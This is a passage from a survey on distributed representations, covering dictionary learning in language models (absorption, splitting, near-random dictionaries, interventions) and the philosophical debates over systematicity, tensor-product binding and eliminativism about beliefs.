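Researchers have since improved these dictionaries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes one for GPT-4 with 16 million latents, of which only 7% were inactive. Other researchers have tried to describe a network's computations as well as its activity. A transcoder, for instance, learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input, using sparse latents whose connections are easier to trace.

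Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used transcoders that span several layers to trace how an 18-layer language model produced its answers. In their graphs, 61% of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, passed only through latents. The other 39% passed through error terms, which contain what the transcoders failed to reproduce. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers judged that such graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

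Simpler methods are often better when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary linear classifiers with probes that use dictionary latents when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. The dictionary probes did better on some datasets but worse on average in every condition. The comparison tested how well the probes detect concepts, though, so a dictionary might still contain directions that the network uses.

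### Splitting and absorption

The single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary became eleven more specific ones in the largest. The split may reflect finer features that Claude really has, or it may result from the training objective, which can favour splitting even when there is nothing finer to find. Makelov and colleagues (2025) showed this with artificial data made of two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions, which by construction had only two features. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower total of error and penalty than the best possible dictionary of two.

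In a related failure, called absorption, a latent stays off in some of the cases it seems to represent. Suppose a network represents "animal" with the direction **w**₁ and "dog" with **w**₂, both of length 1 and at right angles. A cat then produces **w**₁ and a dog produces **w**₁ + **w**₂. A dictionary could have exactly these two directions, or it could have an "animal" latent that is off for dogs and a "dog" latent with the direction **w**₁ + **w**₂.

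| Input | Faithful dictionary | Penalty | Absorbing dictionary | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | "animal" on | 1 | "animal" on | 1 |
| Dog | "animal" and "dog" on | 2 | "dog" on | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The penalties are in units of λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but the absorbing one has the lower penalty. Someone who looked only at what activates the "animal" latent would see nothing wrong, because everything that activates it is an animal.

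Chanin and colleagues (2025) derived a similar example and looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. They found a latent for words that begin with S, but it stayed off for "short", and a latent specific to that word was active instead. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's tendency to give S as the first letter, and no other latent had nearly as large an effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the direction for "begins with S" from the latent before setting it to zero. Across many dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 35%, but the tests covered only first letters and used thresholds set by hand.

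Changes to the training method can reduce absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activity by itself, so a general latent in that part cannot stay inactive in the cases that a specific latent in a later part covers. In Gemma 2 2B, this reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05, but the dictionary explained two percentage points less of the variance. The nesting also imposes a hierarchy on the dictionary, which does not show that the model has the same hierarchy.

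Another approach is to break down the weights instead of the activity. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) did this with a small language model, allowing between half and four times their standard number of components. The number of components in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000, which suggests less splitting than in dictionaries. But removing certain combinations of components that the method had marked as unimportant changed the model's output drastically.

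### Different dictionaries and unexplained activity

If a dictionary contains the network's own features, training it again from different random starting weights should give the same directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports mixed results. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents on the same model, and 94% of the latents in one matched a latent in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of up to about 46 degrees). Other training objectives gave different latents each time. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that reappeared carried most of the useful information. The unstable ones had little effect individually, but together they occupied a similar subspace in each run. So a layer may, for example, have a stable plane but no stable pair of directions in it.

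Which features appear basic also depends on the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It explained about 55% of their variance using roughly four parts per direction. Many of the directions may therefore be combinations of simpler ones. However, Leask and colleagues did not test whether GPT-2 itself uses those parts.

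Every dictionary also leaves part of the activity unexplained. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that the unexplained share of the variance roughly followed the formula

0.186 + 2.708 · *N*^(−0.317)

where *N* is the number of latents. This gives about 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. The share would never fall below 18.6%, but that limit comes from extrapolating the curve beyond the dictionaries they measured. Some of the remainder may be rare features, and some may be activity that isn't sparse at all.

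The activity that latents leave unexplained can affect a network's performance. Marks and colleagues (2025) used latents to trace how a small language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. When they removed the error terms for the main stream of activity between layers, the model's performance fell severely. An explanation in terms of latents may therefore match the model's output only because it includes the error terms.

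### Dictionaries close to random

Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested how much the usual scores depend on learned directions. In some dictionaries, they set either the directions or the weights that switch latents on at random and then froze them. In others, they let the directions change, but only within about 37 degrees of their starting values (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). They trained everything else on activity from real language models and compared the results with fully trained dictionaries.

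| Test | Near-random dictionaries | Fully trained dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Another model predicts a latent's activity from a description of it | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| One latent identifies a named concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing latents changes the model's answers as intended | 0.73 | 0.72 |

They also made artificial data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries of the same size on it. When all features were equally frequent, two common designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 directions, so explained variance did not measure how many of the true directions a dictionary had found. Another design recovered almost all the directions, so the failure is avoidable.

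*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives several reasons not to conclude that dictionary learning is useless. The near-random dictionaries still had trained parts, which can learn when to use a random direction. The gap widened when the test allowed five latents per concept instead of one. The editing test was informative at only one of the three sites, since all scores at the other two were close to 0.5.

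Some other tests do distinguish learned directions from random ones. When Makelov and colleagues edited latents in GPT-2 on a task where the model has to work out which of two people receives something, dictionaries with random directions did much worse than trained ones. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) instead compared dictionaries trained on a model that had learned to predict chess moves with dictionaries trained on a random network. The best dictionaries from the chess model scored 0.48 for how well their latents classified properties of the board, compared with 0.11 for those from the random network. So the dictionaries had captured something the network had learned, although linear probes scored much higher, at 0.98.

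The survey's broader reply is that these failures concern the method and the scores, not whether networks represent features along overlapping directions. Absorption supports this, since it can occur even when the true directions are at right angles. But if a dictionary can look good without finding the network's directions, a good-looking dictionary is weak evidence that the network has those directions.

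### What interventions add

An intervention changes the activity and measures the effect on later layers or on behaviour. With a direction **v** of length 1, there are three common edits:

- Removing the direction replaces **h** with **h** − (**v** · **h**)**v**.
- Adding to the direction replaces **h** with **h** + α**v**, where α is a number the researcher chooses.
- Swapping replaces the part of **h** along **v** with the corresponding part from another input.

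To remove a latent's contribution instead, researchers set *f*ᵢ to zero. Unlike removing a hidden unit, all these edits can test a feature spread over many units.

Interventions can show that a large part of a network's activity has little effect on its output. Braun and colleagues (2024) found that an ordinary dictionary had 593 latents in a cluster around the direction with the most variance, though disrupting that direction hardly changed the model's output after the first token. When they trained the dictionary to preserve the output as well as the activity, the same cluster had only two latents.

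Conversely, a small part of a network's activity can affect its output more than the rest does. In a 2026 study of a proprietary model, Gurnee and colleagues divided activity vectors for concepts into two parts. One was a combination of directions that affect which words the model produces, and it typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. They asked the model to name a member of a category and swapped this part for the corresponding part of another concept. The other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder instead. Nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the experiment.

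### Edits outside normal activity

An edit can also create a state that no input would produce, and the network's response is then weaker evidence of how it normally works. For example, the packing-shed robot presses its button when units A and B add up to more than 1.5. If an experimenter holds A at 2 while a black object passes, the robot presses the button, so A appears to mean "lime". But A normally never exceeds 1, so it cannot trigger a press without B. The experiment shows that A influences the button, but it suggests the wrong content for A.

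The same caution applies to Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the latent's direction can push the model's output towards the bridge, but not what the latent contributes at its usual levels.

Removing a direction can have the same problem if directions overlap. With the earlier directions (1, 0) for green and (0.6, 0.8) for square, a green square produces (1.6, 0.8). Removing the green direction leaves (0, 0.8), whereas a square that isn't green produces (0.6, 0.8). The edited state equals a square with −0.6 of green, which no input produces if features can only be on or off. Subtracting 1 × (1, 0) would give the right answer, but the researcher must already know the feature's value and direction to do that.

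Smaller edits reduce the risk. In another test in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the researchers gave Claude a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone and had it complete "John feels". They set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how much this weakened "sad" relative to "happy". The two latents with the largest effects were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. This kind of edit tests latents that are active on a real input and does not raise any of them above its usual level. But the resulting combination may still be unusual, and later layers may partly compensate for the loss. Swapping in activity from another real input also uses activity that occurs normally, but combining it with the rest of the network's activity can still produce an unusual state.

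### Six levels of claim

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* distinguishes six claims that researchers might make about a feature. The table lists evidence that bears on each one.

| Claim | What it means | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess made without the activity | Any reliable decoding above chance |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder recovers the feature to a stated accuracy | Linear probes for board positions in the chess model |
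| 3. Identification | The method has found the feature's own direction | Recovery of known directions in artificial data |
| 4. Substitution | The network behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces the activity | Behaviour after replacement, without error terms that fill the gaps |
| 5. Causal use | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the proposed route | Removal of the "short" latent in Gemma 2 2B |
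| 6. Faithful mechanism | The explanation predicts the effects of changes that nobody used to build it | New interventions on the latents and connections in a proposed explanation |

A higher-numbered claim doesn't imply all the lower ones. The edits to Claude 3 Sonnet support claim 5 for the latents the researchers tested, but they don't establish claim 3. In Korznikov and colleagues' editing test, near-random directions did as well as trained ones, so a successful edit does not show that the edited direction is the network's own. A dictionary can also contain the right direction but be useless for controlling the feature. In a small artificial network, Bal (2026) found that a well-trained dictionary had directions close to 22 of the true features, but for two of those 22, the matching latent stayed off whenever the feature was present.

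Saying that a network has a feature can mean claim 1, 2 or 3, while saying that it uses the feature means claim 5. Pohl and colleagues' sensitivity corresponds to claim 1 and their functionality to claim 5. Specificity and invariance match none of the numbered claims, but they help determine which feature a claim is about. For example, if most of the ripe apples in a language model's training text are red, increasing a latent for red might make the model write about ripe fruit, and a researcher could mistake the latent for one that represents ripeness.

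## What distribution implies about symbols and beliefs

Philosophers have drawn two conclusions about the mind as a whole from distributed representation, and both depend on what "distributed" means. One is that distributed representations are not symbols, so a mind that uses them doesn't work like a conventional computer. The other is that people have no beliefs of the kind they ordinarily ascribe to each other.

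### Symbols and their parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, define a classical system by two properties. First, it has complex representations whose parts are also representations, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and their arrangement. Second, its processes respond to that arrangement. For example, a machine might write expressions on a tape and follow the rule that whenever *P&Q* ("*P* and *Q*") appears, it writes *P*. The same rule has it write "A" for "A&B" and the first conjunct for a much longer conjunction.

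A network can make the same inference if activity in a node for A&B excites a node for A. But the node for A&B does not contain the node for A. Only its label in a diagram contains an "A", and the network would behave the same under any labels. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that nothing changes if the representation is distributed, so that each node is a pattern over many units. Such a pattern has parts, but they are constituents only if they represent something themselves. In Thorpe's four-unit code, for example, the green square's pattern is 1010, and no part of it means "green" or "square".

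Van Gelder defines distribution as superposition, which conflicts with Newell and Simon's classic definition of a symbolic expression. On their definition, an expression consists of instances of symbols in some physical relation, such as one next to another. Superposed contents have no separate instances to stand in such a relation. In the eight-weight memory, for example, a weight of 3 that results from adding 2 and 1 does not contain a 2 next to a 1. In *Distributed Representation*, van Gelder concluded that distributed schemes are incompatible with both symbols and mental images, at least as cognitive scientists usually define them.

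Van Gelder also has an argument that does not depend on superposition. In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989), he distinguishes two ways of building a complex representation. A concatenative scheme keeps an instance of every constituent in the result, as "P&Q" contains a "P". A functionally compositional scheme needs only reliable procedures for combining constituents and recovering them.

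Van Gelder's example uses Gödel numbers, which logicians assign to formulas. If "not" has the number 3 and *P* has the number 5, "not *P*" gets the number 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. Anyone can recover the 3 and the 5 by counting how many times 1944 can be divided by 2 and by 3, but the numeral "1944" contains neither digit. He thinks connectionist representations of sentences can be compositional in this way without being symbolic.

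### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn's best-known argument starts from the observation that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Anyone who can infer *P* from *P&Q* can also infer it from *P&Q&R*. On a classical theory, this is because related thoughts have the same constituents in different arrangements, and mental processes respond to the arrangement. If each thought instead had its own arbitrary pattern, like the objects in the four-unit code, the ability to think one thought would be no reason to expect the ability to think the other.

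McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, presents the challenge as a dilemma. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it isn't an adequate theory of how the mind is organised. If it explains systematicity by implementing a "language of thought", a system of mental symbols with classical structure, it isn't an alternative to the classical theory. Fodor and Pylyshyn were content with the second outcome. They thought the usual arguments for connectionism made sense only if it was a theory of how the brain implements classical symbols.

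Van Gelder replied that the dilemma leaves out functionally compositional representations. These have an internal structure that isn't symbolic, so they can resemble each other in systematic ways that a process could respond to. In one network, Jordan Pollack stored sequences as patterns over hidden units and recovered their elements in the right order, although no part of a pattern counted as an instance of an element. But van Gelder admitted that connectionists had barely begun to build the processes that systematic thought would require. He thought that perhaps the best argument for the classical view was that such processes might prove infeasible.

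### Tensor products

Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) gave a general method for building such representations, developed in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Suppose the pattern for John is (1, 1) and the pattern for Mary is (1, −1). Their sum is (2, 0) whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John, much as the two dots in the 1986 example did not show which *x* went with which *y*.

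Smolensky's solution gives each role a vector too. The tensor product of two vectors, written **v** ⊗ **w**, lists every product of an entry of **v** with an entry of **w**. The eight-weight memory used the same products as weights, but here they are activity levels. A sentence is the sum of the products of its names and their roles:

**s** = (name of the lover) ⊗ **r**₁ + (name of the loved one) ⊗ **r**₂

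If the lover's role **r**₁ is (1, 0) and the loved one's role **r**₂ is (0, 1), the two sentences have different patterns over four units.

| Sentence | John's product | Mary's product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, −1) | (1, 1, 1, −1) |
| Mary loves John | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, −1, 0) | (1, 1, −1, 1) |

To find out who the lover is, one splits the sum into two pairs and takes the dot product of each pair with (1, 0). For "John loves Mary", the pairs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the dot products are 1 and 1, which is John's pattern. Using the role vector (0, 1) instead gives 1 and −1, which is Mary's pattern.

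In this version, two units represent the lover and the other two represent the loved one. Many connectionist models gave each role its own group of units. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, had a group of input units for each of seven letter positions. Smolensky found such fixed locations unnatural in a connectionist model and wanted roles to be distributed too.

Changing the role vectors to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) has that effect. "John loves Mary" becomes (1.4, 0.2, −0.2, 1.4), and "Mary loves John" becomes (1.4, 0.2, 0.2, −1.4). Every unit now helps represent both people. For "John loves Mary", the dot products of (1.4, 0.2) and (−0.2, 1.4) with (0.6, 0.8) are still 1 and 1, so the lover is still John.

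The role vectors don't have to be at right angles. If they are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), reading with the lover's vector, (1, 0), gives John plus 0.6 of Mary, or (1.6, 0.4). Reading with (1, −0.75), which is at right angles to the other role, gives John exactly. Exact recovery fails only when there are more roles than their space has dimensions. Smolensky expects a network to lose accuracy gradually then, instead of breaking down.

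The method can also represent sentences within sentences, since a whole sentence can fill a role, but this takes more units. In the example, a sentence has four entries, so binding it to a two-entry role takes eight units, and each further level of embedding doubles the number.

### Do these constituents cause anything?

Fodor and Pylyshyn require the physical counterparts of symbols, and their arrangement, to cause the system's behaviour. It isn't enough that someone can recover a constituent. In the version with rotated roles, no group of units has John's pattern (1, 1) while the sentence is active. A classical theorist can therefore object that John's pattern can't cause anything until some further process creates it elsewhere.

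But the sentence can have the right effects without that step. Suppose that the verb is "met" instead of "loves", so that "John met Mary" implies "Mary met John". A network can make this inference by transforming each pair (*a*, *b*) into

(0.96*a* + 0.28*b*, 0.28*a* − 0.96*b*)

This leaves (1.4, 0.2) unchanged and turns (−0.2, 1.4) into (0.2, −1.4), which gives exactly the pattern for "Mary met John". The weights exchange the two role vectors whatever the names are, so the network doesn't have to extract the names first or learn each case separately. Like a classical process, this one responds to how the constituents are arranged, even though the pattern contains no separate instance of either name.

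A classical theorist might answer that John's product with his role is a physical property of the pattern and counts as an instance of a symbol. The network would then implement a classical system. But this answer weakens the requirement that a complex expression literally contain its parts, a requirement van Gelder thinks classical theorists have always taken seriously.

The answer also makes constituents depend on the rest of the network. The four activities for "John loves Mary" can equally be written as the sum of (1, 0) ⊗ (1.4, 0.2) and (0, 1) ⊗ (−0.2, 1.4), which contains neither the vector for John nor the vector for Mary. The division into names and roles is the relevant one if later weights read or exchange those roles. The constituents of a tensor product therefore have causal powers only in a network whose later parts use them.

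Smolensky has a separate reason to deny that he is just implementing symbols. A network that only implemented symbols might be faster and tolerate more damage, but it would be as brittle as other symbolic AI systems. He wants networks to process a grammatical tree by satisfying many soft constraints at once, so that symbolic rules describe the result only approximately. The exchange of roles above follows an exact rule, so it does not show this advantage.

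The possibility of tensor products does not fully explain why thought is systematic. Any name can fill any role in this code because the designer built it that way, and a designer could also build a network that can represent John only as the one who loves. Classical systems have the same problem, since a programmer could write a grammar that allows "John" only before the verb. Both theories must also assume that the system treats all names alike. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's model among several proposed answers to the challenge of explaining systematicity, and finds it generally unclear whether they succeed.

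### Binding in language models

Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activity vector is a sum of features, and the order in which they are added makes no difference. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck perched on a capybara. Adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector would give the same result whichever animal was on top.

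The experiments by Klindt and colleagues raise the same problem. They found that an image network's vector for an elephant, plus its vector for a pink ball, minus its vector for a ball, is close to its vector for a pink elephant. If this were exact, moving "ball" to the other side would give

elephant + pink ball = pink elephant + ball

In this network, the vector for several things together was also roughly the sum of their separate vectors, so an elephant with a pink ball should have nearly the same vector as a pink elephant with a ball. A network that can tell these scenes apart must do so through the differences between its vectors and the exact sums.

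Wattenberg and Viégas survey ways in which a network could add features and still preserve their relations. One is to transform the vectors with different matrices before adding them:

**r** = *A***x** + *B***y**

Suppose *A* leaves the lover's vector unchanged and *B* rotates the loved one's vector by 90 degrees, which turns (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). "John loves Mary" is then (1, 1) + (1, 1) = (2, 2), and "Mary loves John" is (1, −1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 0). The two sentences have different vectors, and representing them takes only two units, half as many as the tensor product. But each name now has two directions in the same space, and with many names these interfere more.

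A transformer's attention layers do something similar when they use a matrix to copy information from one token's vector to another's. If language models bind features in this way, a sparse autoencoder may find two directions for John and list them as separate features. Wattenberg and Viégas call these "echo" features. A researcher who saw only this list might conclude that the network had no shared representation of John across the two roles.

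Echoes could also mislead someone trying to control a model. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous word to each word's vector. "Toxic" then has one direction for the current word and another for the previous one. A probe trained on the last word of a prompt may find only the direction for the previous word, while the model's next word depends more on the direction for the current word.

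Models might also bind by reference. A model that reads about a red circle and a blue square could attach one tag to "red" and "circle" and another to "blue" and "square". Wattenberg and Viégas mention a 2023 proposal by Feng and Steinhardt that involves such "ID" vectors. These tags have no meaning of their own, so researchers looking for interpretable features might overlook them.

Some direct evidence indicates that language models represent relations. Researchers can recover the distance between two words in a sentence's grammatical tree from the words' vectors in a middle layer of BERT. This is evidence that the vectors carry information about structure, but not that BERT uses a particular binding method. Wattenberg and Viégas consider it an open question whether real networks produce echoes as their simplified model does.

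### The argument against beliefs

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. Eliminativism about beliefs is the view that beliefs do not exist. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue only that if a certain kind of connectionist model is the right account of human memory, then eliminativism is true.

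Ramsey, Stich and Garon argue that folk psychology treats beliefs as functionally discrete states that have meanings and cause behaviour. Someone can lose one belief while keeping the rest, as when Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. One belief can also be active while another is idle. Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs, and either fact would disprove the butler's alibi. When Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, folk psychology assumes there is a fact about whether he used the belief about the hotel, the belief about the train or both.

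Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument applies only to models that store information across many weights, have hidden units with no straightforward meaning, and are theories of cognition rather than of how the brain implements some other theory. The argument would therefore not apply if distributed representations are a way to implement semantic networks, as Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart view them.

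Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to classify 16 propositions as true or false. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". Eight input units coded the animal and eight coded what it has. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, although neither proposition was in the training set.

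All sixteen judgements depend on the same 68 weights and five biases, so Ramsey and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one proposition played a role in a particular judgement. In a semantic network, by contrast, one could delete the part that stores "Dogs have fur".

They then trained another network in the same way on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no set of differences corresponded to the added proposition. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because separate training runs can produce different weights even for the same propositions. But it supports the related point that, although folk psychology generalises about people who believe that dogs have fur, the networks that store this proposition seem to have nothing in common that would make them a group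 in a theory of weights.

Replacing a theory with a much better one doesn't always show that the things in the old theory never existed. Copernicus changed what astronomers believed about the planets without showing that there were none. Ramsey and colleagues think beliefs would be more like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning released, because nothing in the new theory resembles them closely enough. They admit that this is a judgement call. They quote the philosopher William Lycan, who would give up large parts of the common-sense theory and still say that "belief" refers to something. Ramsey and colleagues object that the same leniency would let chemists say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen.

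### Replies to the argument

Some critics proposed that a belief is an activity pattern, such as the distinctive pattern in the first network's four hidden units when it received "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues reply that people can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, while a network has at most one activity pattern at a time. Others proposed that a belief is a lasting disposition to produce the pattern. But all these dispositions depend on the same weights, and Ramsey and colleagues see no way for one to be active while another is idle.

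In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) argues that they confuse two levels of description. A state can be discrete in one science even if nothing discrete corresponds to it in a more basic one. The gene for sickle-cell anaemia has a distinct role in molecular genetics, but the chemical structure that realises it may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Similarly, a belief might have effects of its own even if a theory of weights and units doesn't single it out. Egan also doubts that people lose beliefs strictly one at a time. If Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he has unplugged something.

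Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, challenge the inference from shared weights. They take Ramsey and colleagues to assume that if the weights and units that encode one representation are active, every other representation encoded by them is active too. They offer a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation.

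The eight-weight memory has the same property. Its two pairs share every weight, but subtracting **y**₂**x**₂ᵀ removes the second pair. If the inputs are orthogonal, this leaves recall of the first pair unchanged, because the second pair contributes nothing to the output when **x**₁ is the input. If the inputs overlap, the second pair contributes part of that output. In both cases, there is an answer to whether the second pair played a role.

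Ramsey and colleagues could reply that the discrete items in this memory aren't really distributed, since the pairs no longer share weights when the input is described in terms of **x**₁ and **x**₂. The answer also depends on which pairs the memory is supposed to hold, which its weights don't determine. If it had instead learned its responses to (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), recall from **x**₁ would use half of each pair's output, and neither pair would be idle.

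Their own network is a harder case, because its inputs overlap a lot. "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" share six of their eight active input units. This overlap probably helps the network generalise to "Cats have legs". In a network of this kind, completely independent propositions would give no support to new ones. People's beliefs do support each other, so folk psychology can't require complete independence. The dispute is partly about how much independence it requires.

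Ramsey and colleagues also conceded that the discovery of a hidden system of discrete coding in such networks would seriously undermine their argument. They had no proof that no such system existed, but they thought critics had to show that one was likely. *Folk Psychology, Eliminativism, and the Present State of Connectionism* (2021) returns to the argument three decades later. Interpretability research now offers ways to look for such coding.

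Results from language models bear on this question, although the researchers were not studying beliefs. For example, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for the word "short" in Gemma 2 2B that strongly affected which first letter the model gave for that word. So a direction that overlaps with others can be active on one occasion and inactive on another. But a latent is part of an activity pattern, so it doesn't last as a belief does, and this one represents a word rather than a proposition.

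The decomposition of weights by Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) is closer to what a defender of beliefs needs, because weights persist between inputs. A component that stored one proposition and mattered only on some occasions would be a good candidate for a belief. However, components that the method marked as unimportant could still matter in combination, so they were not idle. The evidence supports separable features more clearly than separable beliefs.

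### Other senses of "distributed"

Many of these arguments fail if "distributed" has a different meaning.

| Sense of "distributed" | Are the representations non-symbolic? | Does this rule out discrete beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| Many units represent each item | Not necessarily, since a symbol can take up many units | No, each belief could have forty units of its own |
| Features combine freely, as in the eight-unit code | No, because each pattern has a part for colour and a part for shape | No, because this concerns how contents combine, not how they are stored |
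| Several contents share the same units or weights at once | Yes, on van Gelder's definition | Only if the contents can't be active or removed separately |
| A layer has more features than dimensions | Yes, if symbols must have separate physical instances | No, because one feature can be active while another is not |

Population codes alone don't support either conclusion, because a group of noisy cells can encode one direction of movement without combining contents as a sentence does or storing many propositions.

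Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection doesn't depend on any of the senses of "distributed" in the table. Thorpe's sixteen-unit code is local, but like the four-unit code it has no constituents for colour and shape, so the objection applies equally to both. The eight-unit code avoids the objection, although many people would call it distributed.

The two conclusions are also independent of each other. In Ramsey and colleagues' network, the same pattern over the same eight input units represents "dogs" in every statement about dogs. Its inputs therefore have constituents in the classical sense, although its memory has no obvious part for each proposition. Conversely, a filing system could keep each proposition in its own drawer under an arbitrary code number. Someone could add or remove one proposition at a time, but the number for "John loves Mary" would share no part with the number for "Mary loves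 John".
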